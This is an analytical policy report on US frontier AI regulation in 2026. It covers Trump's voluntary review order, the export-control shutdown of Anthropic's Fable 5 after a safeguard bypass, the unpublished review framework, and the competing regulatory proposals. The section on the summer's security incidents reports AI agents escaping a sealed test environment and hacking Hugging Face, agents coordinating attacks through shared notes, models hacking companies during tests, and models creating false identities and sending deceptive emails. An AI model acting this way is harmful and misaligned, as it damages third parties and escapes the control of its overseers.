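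Both sides cited China. Sacks warned that reviews would slow American developers, while some officials feared that without reviews China could use new American models to attack the United States.

### What Trump signed

Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June without a ceremony. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to create a classified test of models' cyber abilities and design the voluntary framework. The NSA director decides which models are covered, after consulting CISA and several White House and defence officials.

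Suppose Harrier's developer asks whether its model is covered, and the NSA director decides that it is. On 1 September the developer gives officials access, under agreed protections for its secrets. Officials can have exclusive access until 1 October. Meanwhile, the developer and the government choose the trusted partners that will get Harrier next, perhaps a power company and a firm that writes software for banks. The public gets it after them, on a date the order lets the developer choose.

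Under the order, the 30-day period ends when the model goes to trusted partners, so the public may wait considerably longer, as Hayes and colleagues note. News reports often described the period as a wait before public release. The order also sets no deadline for the NSA to answer the developer's first question and no procedure for resolving disagreements over partners. Transformer's *Trump's AI executive order was inevitable* adds that the order does not settle what happens if a model proves unacceptably risky, and that it covers only cyber threats.

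The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and judges models against it, with no outside check for mistakes, and that companies have no public criteria for telling whether they could become trusted partners. The paper recommends that federally funded research centres check the assessments and that NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, publish criteria for partners. The administration finished the framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

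The order may have changed little for companies that already worked with CAISI. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes it largely as extending existing practice to more agencies. That still matters to developers, because more officials will handle their unreleased models and an intelligence agency now has the final say on whether a model is covered.

### What changed in twelve days

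BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, found only two notable differences between the order and its May draft. The maximum period fell from 90 days to 30, and the Commerce Secretary joined the officials the lead agencies must consult. The draft had named only the director of NIST.

Sacks called the shorter period a "game changer" because developers could now take part without delaying their releases, according to MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026). A source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) also credited Sacks and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, with the language against licensing. That language was already in the draft that Trump refused to sign, so it cannot explain why he changed his mind.

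The politics changed more. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross revived the order. Executives at several of the largest AI companies told the administration that it could not put off a decision forever because their models were becoming more powerful. Officials worked through the weekend and met on Monday 1 June, with Sacks joining by phone. Trump decided that enough of the industry accepted 30 days and approved the order that night.

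Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought Sacks had won the battle over delay but "lost the war". The evidence mostly supports Cooksey. Although the review is shorter, a later president could still make it compulsory, and the government keeps its part in choosing partners. Sacks may have cared most about speed from the start, since he had asked for a shorter period before the cancellation. Or he may have accepted the best terms he could get once Wiles and Bessent had persuaded Trump.

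Anthropic, OpenAI and Google called the signed order an important step. Senator Bernie Sanders, who wanted much stronger rules, said it did almost nothing to protect Americans.

### What a delay costs a developer

Sacks and the companies that asked for 14 days treated time as the main cost of a review. How much a delay costs depends on how long a new model stays ahead of its rivals. The figures below are illustrative, not measurements. If neither the developer nor its rival would otherwise have waited, then:

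share of lead lost = (developer's wait − rival's wait) ÷ length of lead

Suppose Harrier would be the best model on the market for 90 days before a rival matched it. If only Harrier's release is delayed, a 90-day review uses up the whole lead, a 30-day review a third of it, and a 14-day review about 16%.

| Harrier's lead | 90-day review | 30-day review | 14-day review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days, rival does not wait | 50% | 17% | 8% |
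| 90 days, rival does not wait | 100% | 33% | 16% |
| 45 days, rival does not wait | 200% | 67% | 31% |
| Any length, rival waits equally long | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At 200%, the rival would reach the market 45 days before Harrier. So even a modest review is expensive when the lead is short. If the rival waits just as long, Harrier keeps its whole lead, though its developer still earns the money later.

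Uneven treatment can matter as much as the length of the review. If officials review Harrier for 30 days but its rival for only 14, Harrier loses 16 days of a 90-day lead, or about 18%. If the rival's model falls just below the classified threshold, or the rival declines to take part, Harrier loses the full 30 days. Frazier and Rozenshtein acknowledge that a company that takes part ships later than one that doesn't, but they think the security gained is worth the delay.

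The calculation also assumes that Harrier is ready to sell on the day the review begins. A developer that needs a month for its own final tests can run them while officials examine the model. A 30-day review would then add no delay, while a 90-day review would add 60 days and use up two-thirds of a 90-day lead. This is the strongest argument for calling the change a game changer, but it fails if the NSA is slow to decide whether the model is covered or if the trusted partners need additional weeks.

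A week after the signing, Sacks said that America led China by six to nine months and that every month counted (Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). He was arguing against FDA-style approval, not the order he had helped to shorten. On his figures, a 30-day delay that Chinese developers did not share would use up 11% to 17% of the lead, and a 90-day delay would use up a third to a half. But these percentages apply to when customers get a model. The developer can keep training its successor during the review, so America's technical lead should shrink by less.

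The length of a review also affects how many people the government can assign to each model. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a recent three-month period in which developers released six models. If each had needed a 90-day review, CAISI would have had about six reviews under way at once, with perhaps four employees on each. With 30-day reviews, it would have had two at once, with about twelve employees on each. The total staff time per model is the same, but a 30-day review leaves less time to run tests that must be done in sequence and to fix any flaws they reveal.

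The delay also affects downstream customers. If the next version of a model fixes a known fault, a hospital that uses the current one may have to work with the fault for another month. Hayes and colleagues expect most businesses to lose little ground to competitors, because they will all be waiting. The exception is a business whose competitor becomes a trusted partner. A bank left off the list could spend those weeks defending its systems with an older model, and there is no published standard for how to qualify.

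## The government-ordered shutdown of Claude Fable 5, June and July 2026

Trump's order of 2 June gave officials no power to stop a release, but the Commerce Department claimed that power under export law. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the department barred foreign nationals from using it or Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers that night. The US government had never before used export controls to pull a commercial AI product off the market, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

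### Nineteen days offline

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the discovery during a White House call about something else. Officials urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did so that day, adding that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every developer's frontier models. The next day officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the weakness or withdraw the model.

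At 5:21 p.m. in Washington, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, and it faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times (2026), which reprinted Bloomberg's report on the letter.

American export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The ban therefore covered Anthropic's foreign employees and a French engineer in San Francisco as well as a customer in Paris. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. An American address and bank card do not prove citizenship, and a company that pays for one account may let hundreds of employees use it. By 10 p.m. Anthropic had cut everyone off,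 though its older models stayed online.

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that co-founder Tom Brown then met Lutnick, while chief executive Dario Amodei took a smaller role to reduce friction. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

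Fable 5 stayed offline longer despite its extra safeguards, presumably because officials could vet a list of organisations but not the whole public. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### Did Anthropic refuse to fix the flaw?

David Sacks, still an adviser to Trump, gave the government's version on 13 June. He claimed that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the administration had then acted reluctantly, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Officials quoted in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) also accused the company of failing to "honor" the June order, although it was voluntary. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the problem, and Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's release.

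These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic disputed that the flaw was serious and did not withdraw the model before the deadline. Sacks could fairly call that a refusal, while Anthropic could say it had only disagreed about the urgency. It is unclear whether the company offered a fix during those 90 minutes.

In its defence, Anthropic mainly argued that weaker models could do everything Fable 5 had done for Amazon's researchers. It later reported that its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 had all matched Fable 5's results. If so, the same abilities remained available in other models after Fable 5 was withdrawn.

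Many outside experts agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, had seen a copy of Amazon's findings and thought they concerned defensive work, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders objected to the shutdown in an open letter that named other models with the same capability. Security teams use these models and had their own reason to want Fable 5 back, but anyone with access to the other models could check the comparison.

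Sacks replied that a way to operate a cyberweapon had to be serious. Anthropic judged the flaw by what the researchers had obtained, while officials judged it by what it implied about the barrier between Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Someone who found one way around the barrier might find another that gave them more access. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) notes that Britain's AI Security Institute had also reported progress in getting past the safeguards. The experts' evidence supports Anthropic on the Amazon finding but does not settle whether the barrier could be bypassed in more serious ways.

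In July Jeffrey Kessler, head of the export controls bureau, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said CAISI, not his bureau, assessed models. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. If so, this casts doubt on Kessler's account, although even strong safeguards may be too weak for a sufficiently dangerous model.

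Officials may also have been worried about who had access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic told the government it had added about 50 organisations to an approved list of 111. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut off a telecommunications company when asked, but the National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5's release.

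This would help explain why Lutnick also barred Mythos 5. Mythos 5 lacked many of Fable 5's safeguards, so a way around them added little to the danger it posed. Anthropic says the White House did not mention Chinese access to Mythos when the two discussed the Fable 5 flaw.

### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it needs a licence. Kessler said that, unlike licence decisions, such letters do not require formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. This made the letter quick to issue, but its use in this case may not have been lawful.

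Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, yet restricted people from every country. Fable 5's users also received only the model's answers, not the model itself, and the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules.

The government's best reply is that a rival could collect enough of the model's answers to train an imitation, so access eventually gives away the technology. But the rules on foreigners inside the United States already exempt compiled software, even though someone determined can reverse-engineer it. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground".

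### Why Anthropic supports a power to block models

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a law that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. The company objected that officials had given only verbal evidence and that Lutnick's letter contained no details of the danger.

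A law could have set a published threshold for what counts as a serious flaw, required a written finding, given the developer a week to respond and allowed an appeal. Anthropic could have lost under such a law without contradicting its support for a blocking power.

Anthropic also objected to the standard for withdrawing a model. It argued that no developer can make safeguards impossible to get round, so if every developer had to withdraw a model over one narrow flaw, new releases would halt across the industry. A fair and transparent law with the same standard would have the same result. Anthropic's support for a blocking power therefore depends on where Congress sets the threshold.

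A company can also praise a power before it exists and then oppose every use of it. Anthropic's record is mixed. It backed the May draft of Trump's order, but in 2024 it asked California to drop penalties for poor safety practices that had not yet caused harm.

Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick for many of the things Anthropic said were missing. In a letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked what standard he had applied, whether other models had the same ability, how much warning Anthropic had received and who could lift the restriction.

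### What American customers lost

Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, sells drafting and case-management software to lawyers and relies on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. On 23 June it sued the government, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and arguing that it was falling permanently behind its competitors.

Legion had reason to use strong words because it planned to seek an emergency court order. It had access to Fable 5 for only three days before the shutdown, and Anthropic's earlier models still worked. Its complaint about nationality was more convincing. If Anthropic had found a way to restore the model only to Americans, Legion would have had to split one team by nationality, with only the Americans able to use its best tool.

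Law firms anticipated that problem for their own clients and staff. Steptoe warned that international firms might have to restrict access to tools by citizenship instead of by job. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to find every program that could send requests to the two models, including programs that switch to the newest version automatically. It also advised them to check whether a substitute would meet their promises to customers and to review their supplier arrangements. There is little public evidence of how many companies followed this advice or changed a contract.

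### Did customers leave Anthropic?

American spending data show no sign that customers left in large numbers. Ramp, a finance company, tracks payments by its business customers. According to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026), 42.4% of businesses paid Anthropic in June, up 1.4 percentage points in a month, while OpenAI's share was almost unchanged at 39.5%. Ramp later reported that Anthropic's share rose to 43.5% in July (*Cracks in the AI Thesis*) and 43.8% in August (*Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*).

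These figures count a business as a customer however little it spends. A company that moved half its work to OpenAI in June would still appear as an Anthropic customer, so a partial shift might not show up in the data.

Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* (2026) measures spending, using a smaller and noisier set of card payments. It puts Anthropic's share of spending on AI platforms at 47.6% in June, slightly behind OpenAI, and 67.9% in July. Total spending in the sample doubled between the two months, so spending on Anthropic roughly tripled while spending on OpenAI rose by about a quarter. The rebound is consistent with customers holding back spending while Fable 5 was offline, but a few large bills can move these figures.

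Slash's data also show no sign that companies rushed to add a second supplier. Among software companies and start-ups with meaningful spending on either developer, the share paying both fell from 26.8% in June to 15.4% in July.

Anthropic lost some revenue. Its growth suffered in June, largely because of the order, and then recovered, according to *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Hammond, 2026). Its July revenue was equivalent to $65 billion a year, up from $47 billion in May.

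Fable 5 was less popular than expected after its return, accounting for 11.4% of businesses' spending on Anthropic's models. Analysts and investors told Hammond that price and performance mattered more to customers than fear of another shutdown. Anthropic still warned potential shareholders that the government could take similar action again, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*.

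### Britain and the EU ask for exemptions

Tom Tugendhat, a British member of Parliament and former security minister, said dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight. CX Today's *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* reports that another member, Al Carns, said hospitals had been piloting the model. Neither named the hospitals in these statements. The model was only three days old, so the trials cannot have progressed far, and the immediate effect on patients was probably small.

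The order cut off Britain's AI Security Institute while it was still evaluating the models, which stopped an allied government from looking for the kind of weakness that worried the US government.

Prime Minister Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend asking the White House for an exemption and was reportedly told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* (2026). Chandler (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies* that the EU also sought an exemption. European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier accepted that the new models raised serious security concerns but said emergency measures should not discriminate against partners.

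The French politicians Jordan Bardella and Bruno Retailleau described the ban as a wake-up call and urged Europeans to support companies such as the French AI developer Mistral. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch", according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

Replacing American models will be difficult. Fortune (2026) notes that Mistral's models trail the American ones and that expensive energy, scarce capital and regulation have slowed the construction of European data centres. The shutdown strengthened the case for a £500 million national AI programme that Britain had already set up. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* cites the shutdown as an example of the risk the programme should reduce. It also describes a coding model that the start-up Cosine is training under the programme, with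 BT, Lloyds and NatWest among the companies helping to shape it.

### What Anthropic agreed to

Lutnick said he had lifted the controls because Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on rules for current and future models, and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises. Anthropic published a more detailed list of commitments but gave no figures for the staff or computing power involved.

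| What Anthropic promised or changed | Likely cost to the company or its users |
|---|---|
| Give officials early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards | Staff time and a possible delay before release |
| Tell officials quickly about serious flaws and misuse, and show them threat reports before publication | Disclosure of the company's own weaknesses |
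| Set up joint research teams and provide computing power for government tests | Staff and computing power that customers cannot use |
| Help build a voluntary security standard for the industry | Rivals gain from its tests and tools |
| Add a safety classifier that blocks the Amazon method in over 99% of cases | More false positives in everyday coding |

Anthropic already gave CAISI early access, so the first promise partly formalised existing practice. Programmers faced the most immediate drawbacks. If Anthropic was right that the original flaw exposed only routine defensive work, programmers lost some harmless uses of Fable 5 for very little extra safety.

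Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of such flaws. It would score how much a flaw adds to what other tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it and how easily they could learn of it. A common scale would have made June's dispute more precise. But the first criterion closely follows Anthropic's own defence, so officials may want a say in its weight.

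The settlement also made the June order look less voluntary. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the route in the order. Sacks had warned in May that a voluntary review would become compulsory, but three weeks later he was defending the order, which gave developers a strong reason to volunteer.

### Would a predictable rule have met less resistance?

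The shutdown took Fable 5 offline for 19 days, less time than the 30-day review Anthropic had welcomed ten days earlier. If Fable 5 had a 90-day lead over its rivals, the shutdown used up about 21% of it. Anthropic still objected much more strongly to the shutdown. A developer can plan a launch around a review, whereas the shutdown interrupted work customers had already begun. The shutdown also had no end date, and Anthropic could not tell exactly what would satisfy officials.

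In the same month, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to partners that officials had approved, at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process wasn't quite optimal, and the company called such reviews unsustainable, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). But OpenAI didn't accuse the government of breaking basic principles of fairness, as Anthropic had. This may be because no OpenAI customer had lost a model already in use, though the company was also on better terms with the White House.

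Lutnick's silence also made it easier for people with different views to oppose him together. Defense One (2026) reports that the security experts asked for public consultation, transparent enforcement and time to fix faults. People could support those requests whether they thought Fable 5 was dangerous or harmless. A published standard would probably have divided the opponents, because some would have found it reasonable.

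Officials could answer that advance notice of a dangerous flaw gives attackers time to use it. That justifies acting quickly, but it doesn't explain why Lutnick withheld his reasons from the company that had to fix the flaw.

This case alone is not enough to separate the effects of the order's suddenness and secrecy from those of its other features. The order was also unusually broad, rested on a doubtful reading of the law and targeted a company already suing the government. Britain's main complaint was the loss of access, which months of notice would not have prevented. More useful comparisons would be a sudden order against a developer on good terms with the White House, or a broad ban with clear reasons and a month's warning.

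The shutdown's end also does not show whether resistance worked, because public criticism, a lawsuit, allied lobbying and Anthropic's concessions all came within the same 18 days. Lutnick credited the company's cooperation, but he wanted other developers to cooperate and so had a strong incentive to say this.

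## The unpublished review framework and the bills in Congress, July to December 2026

In June, Trump ordered a review framework, which officials finished by the 1 August deadline but decided not to publish. Developers could have learned from it what officials expected of them, which Anthropic had struggled to find out during the Fable 5 shutdown. Because it wasn't published, a few large developers have heard the rules, but their smaller competitors, their customers and the public have not.

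### What the framework covers

On 4 August, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies went to Washington to go over the framework. The administration had no plans to release it, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026), a source says that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed it. Those who attended agreed to the arrangement.

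Reports suggest that a model is covered if it is closed, has state-of-the-art abilities and presents a risk to national security. Nolan's source said officials had not clearly defined the last two conditions. Officials want the version they review, for up to 30 days, to be as close as possible to the one customers will get, so their results should apply to the finished product. But a developer that learns of a serious fault at that stage has little time to retrain the model.

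The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* reports that officials and companies were still negotiating how to disclose the results of the classified tests, which measures to use and when the framework would take effect, so it was less finished than the announcement implied.

The developer would also have to keep the model in a high-security environment during the review, log access in detail and limit which employees could use it. These requirements could hurt a developer more than delayed sales would. Developers use new models internally before they sell them, often to write code and run experiments. If Harrier's developer had to keep most of its engineers away from the model for 30 days, work on the next version would slow down too.

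Internal use can be dangerous, and reviews that begin just before a public release usually miss the danger. Several accidents that summer happened inside companies, before any customer was involved.

### The summer's security incidents

In July an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, escaped a sealed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agent used two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI took responsibility five days later and said it had deliberately left safeguards off for the test. Its researchers later traced the incident to early May, when agents that were struggling with security tasks began leaving one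 another notes in an internal software repository. They later shared partial attacks and divided up the work.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during tests, after a misunderstanding with a contractor left the test environment connected to the internet. Meta reported a similar accident the following week. In its own tests, Britain's AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created false identities and sent deceptive emails. The institute had given them internet access and turned off important safeguards. It said the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours.

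These incidents made it much harder to argue that frontier models needed no oversight. They are weaker evidence for the August framework, because a 30-day review before release begins after a developer has run most of its own tests. They also show that testing can cause harm, which is a good reason for the framework's rules on secure environments.

### Which models have gone through it?

The government reviewed several models while it was still writing the framework. It worked with OpenAI before the general release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and on 21 July Google said it had given officials early access to a model called 3.5 Flash Cyber.

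There is little public evidence about which models have gone through the finished framework since August. In December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) said that a proposed law requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. This suggests that leading developers now wait for officials' agreement. But without a list of reviews and their dates, outsiders cannot check whether a company the White House favours gets a faster answer than one that is suing it.

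### Open-weight and smaller developers

The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, and companies that publish them disagree about whether this helps. The omission spares them a delay of up to 30 days, which is useful to a developer trying to catch up. But some told Nolan that customers might prefer "government-approved" closed models. A hospital might then turn down an equally safe open model that would have let it keep patients' records on its own computers.

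Some of these companies don't know whether they could submit a model voluntarily or what would happen if they did. Smaller developers also fear that private talks between officials and a few large companies will shape the whole market, and they can't easily propose amendments to a document they haven't seen.

The omission is odd on security grounds. US officials worry a great deal about the open-weight models of the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which are close behind the leading American models. The government could not make those companies wait 30 days, but its testers could download and examine their published models without permission. An American open-weight developer could also submit a model before publishing it, when a review would be most useful.

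### Secrecy and its critics

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for enforceable AI rules, objected that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only technology companies know what's in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who had called the June order's voluntary nature a fiction, now described a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that he expected to be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat with a rival plan in Congress, wanted the reviews done in public by a civilian agency instead of the national security agencies.

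These critics would not agree on a replacement, because Thierer wants less regulation and the other two want binding rules. Publishing the framework would meet part of each objection, but Thierer would still oppose a review that companies could not safely refuse, and Trahan would still want a different agency in charge.

It is unclear why the administration kept the framework secret. Officials have good reason to hide the test questions and the exact scores that count as dangerous, because a developer could otherwise train a model to score just below the threshold, and a hostile government could learn which abilities American officials fear most. But the administration could publish what the review requires, how long it lasts and how developers can contest the result without revealing the test questions.

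Supporters also argue that a voluntary scheme now is better than a compulsory one that arrives years late. This is a reason for accepting a voluntary review, but not for keeping its rules unpublished.

### Three leaders, three designs

The heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for regulating frontier models within five weeks that summer. Constantin (2026), in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, finds that all three wanted independent outsiders to test models before release, a single body to set standards and restrict access to dangerous models, and the United States to lead. They differed mainly over who should have the power to stop a release.

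Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body modelled on Finra, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. AI developers would pay for it, but independent technical experts would hold most of its board seats. It would test models for cyber and biological dangers, and for deception and other risks from AI agents. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, every model, open or closed, American or foreign, would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market. Start-ups and academic projects would be exempt.

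Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with legal power to block unsafe models. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for a US-led international forum. OpenAI had also published a domestic plan in June. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* reports that the plan included compulsory testing by CAISI, independent audits and whistleblower protection.

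| | Hassabis | Amodei | Altman and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would run it | An industry-funded body under US supervision | A federal agency | A US-led forum abroad, CAISI at home |
| Tests before release | Voluntary at first, compulsory later | Compulsory | Compulsory at home |
| What it needs most | Independence from the companies that fund it | An act of Congress | More staff at CAISI and other governments' cooperation |

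Hassabis's design was the easiest to start, which may be why it won quick support from Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Elon Musk called it a good starting point. But Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, told TechCentral that similar international bodies in finance worked because breaking their standards carried real penalties. He also warned that a process limited to companies would solve the companies' problems while letting governments appear to act.

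The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argued that the compulsory tests in OpenAI's plan would mean little until CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It also questioned whether the United States needs a new industry of private assessors to examine about five developers. Government testers might be faster and more independent.

None of the plans would take away the power that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used in June. Unless Congress changed export law, a developer could pass every test in Hassabis's scheme and still receive a letter ordering it to cut off foreign users.

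The plans also gave little say to countries that use frontier models without building them. TechCentral, a South African publication, points out that no African government would have a voice on Hassabis's board. Hassabis also did not explain how an American body would get Chinese developers to submit their models. Tang Jie, founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, argues that security comes from broad access rather than technological barriers, and he released Zhipu's latest model openly.

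His argument has some force in cybersecurity. If every hospital and water company can run a strong model, many more defenders can look for flaws than if one American company chooses fifty partners. But attackers get the model on the same day, and defenders may need weeks to fix the flaws it finds. The argument is weaker for biology, because a software update can't protect a population against a new virus. Zhipu also has a commercial reason to favour broad access, since free models can win customers from American companies that charge for theirs.

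### The dispute over regulatory capture

In July the administration was considering a regulator much like the one Hassabis had described. Officials later circulated a draft order to create a self-regulatory organisation for developers of the most advanced models, but work on it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The White House was still divided in September, after senior officials had met almost daily for months to discuss guardrails (Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026)).

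On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging developers to slow the growth of AI's abilities. Altman, Hassabis and Musk agreed with him. The next day David Sacks, who now chaired the president's council of science advisers, told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down. In a post reproduced by Townhall (2026), a conservative outlet that sided with him, he argued that the two companies had a duopoly at the frontier and didn't need anyone's permission. He accused them of wanting a cartel, an approval process that would override product liability, and evaluators who would police competitors that were not at the frontier. He wrote that if they did not slow down on their own, it would show that the campaign was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

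Trump dismissed the companies too, but he thought the rules could ruin the leading developers, whereas Sacks thought they would enrich them. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". The rules could do either, depending on how severe they are, so it matters a great deal which ones the companies would accept.

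Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, has given the best answer to Sacks's demand that companies simply slow down. He argues that they face a collective action problem, because a company that takes more care than its competitors falls behind them (MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*). If Anthropic paused for two months and OpenAI did not, customers could still buy a dangerous model, and Anthropic would have lost sales for little gain in safety. The companies could agree to pause together, but an agreement between competitors can break antitrust law. Plaintiffs have already sued over the developers' alleged coordination to "pace" AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

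Sacks's claim about liability doesn't fit OpenAI's published plan, in which the company accepted liability for severe harms and rejected any general immunity. His point about competitors is stronger, because although Hassabis would exempt start-ups, a large company that trailed the leaders might still have to pay for the same tests. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's proposal reflects both real concern about safety and commercial interest, since compulsory American reviews would favour rich companies and could shut cheap Chinese open models out of the market.

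Sacks also questioned the independence of METR, a non-profit evaluator that he said was entangled with Anthropic's investors and staff. People who disagree with Sacks's politics can have the same concern. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) recalls that before the financial crisis banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and many bad securities got top grades. Lorica is generally cautious about new regulation, but he favours independent testing and thinks its results could help customers compare models and insurers set prices.

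### A one-page accord

On 29 September Trump chose self-policing, signing a one-page accord with Altman, Amodei, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, create an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor and have an independent committee of the board oversee the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the text says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn these steps into law.

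A task force of senior officials has since added dates. The companies are to have the internal team and the auditor in place by the end of 2026, and they aim to have their board committees review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

The accord addresses the summer's incidents more directly than the August framework does, because it covers models in training and promises controls to stop them from gaining unintended access to other systems. But each company chooses its own auditor, and the government has not stated a penalty for a company that breaks its promise.

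### FRONTIER and the fight over state laws

Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, were already working on binding rules before the incidents. On 4 June they released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required frontier developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and undergo outside audits twice a year. In return, it would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models, though not how people use them.

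Most of the opposition concerned that last exchange. The AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of trade unions, said it would welcome serious regulation but not a bill that restricted what states could do. Public Citizen and Americans for Responsible Innovation also opposed the override. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it displaced so much state law. Changing the override could win over some of these opponents.

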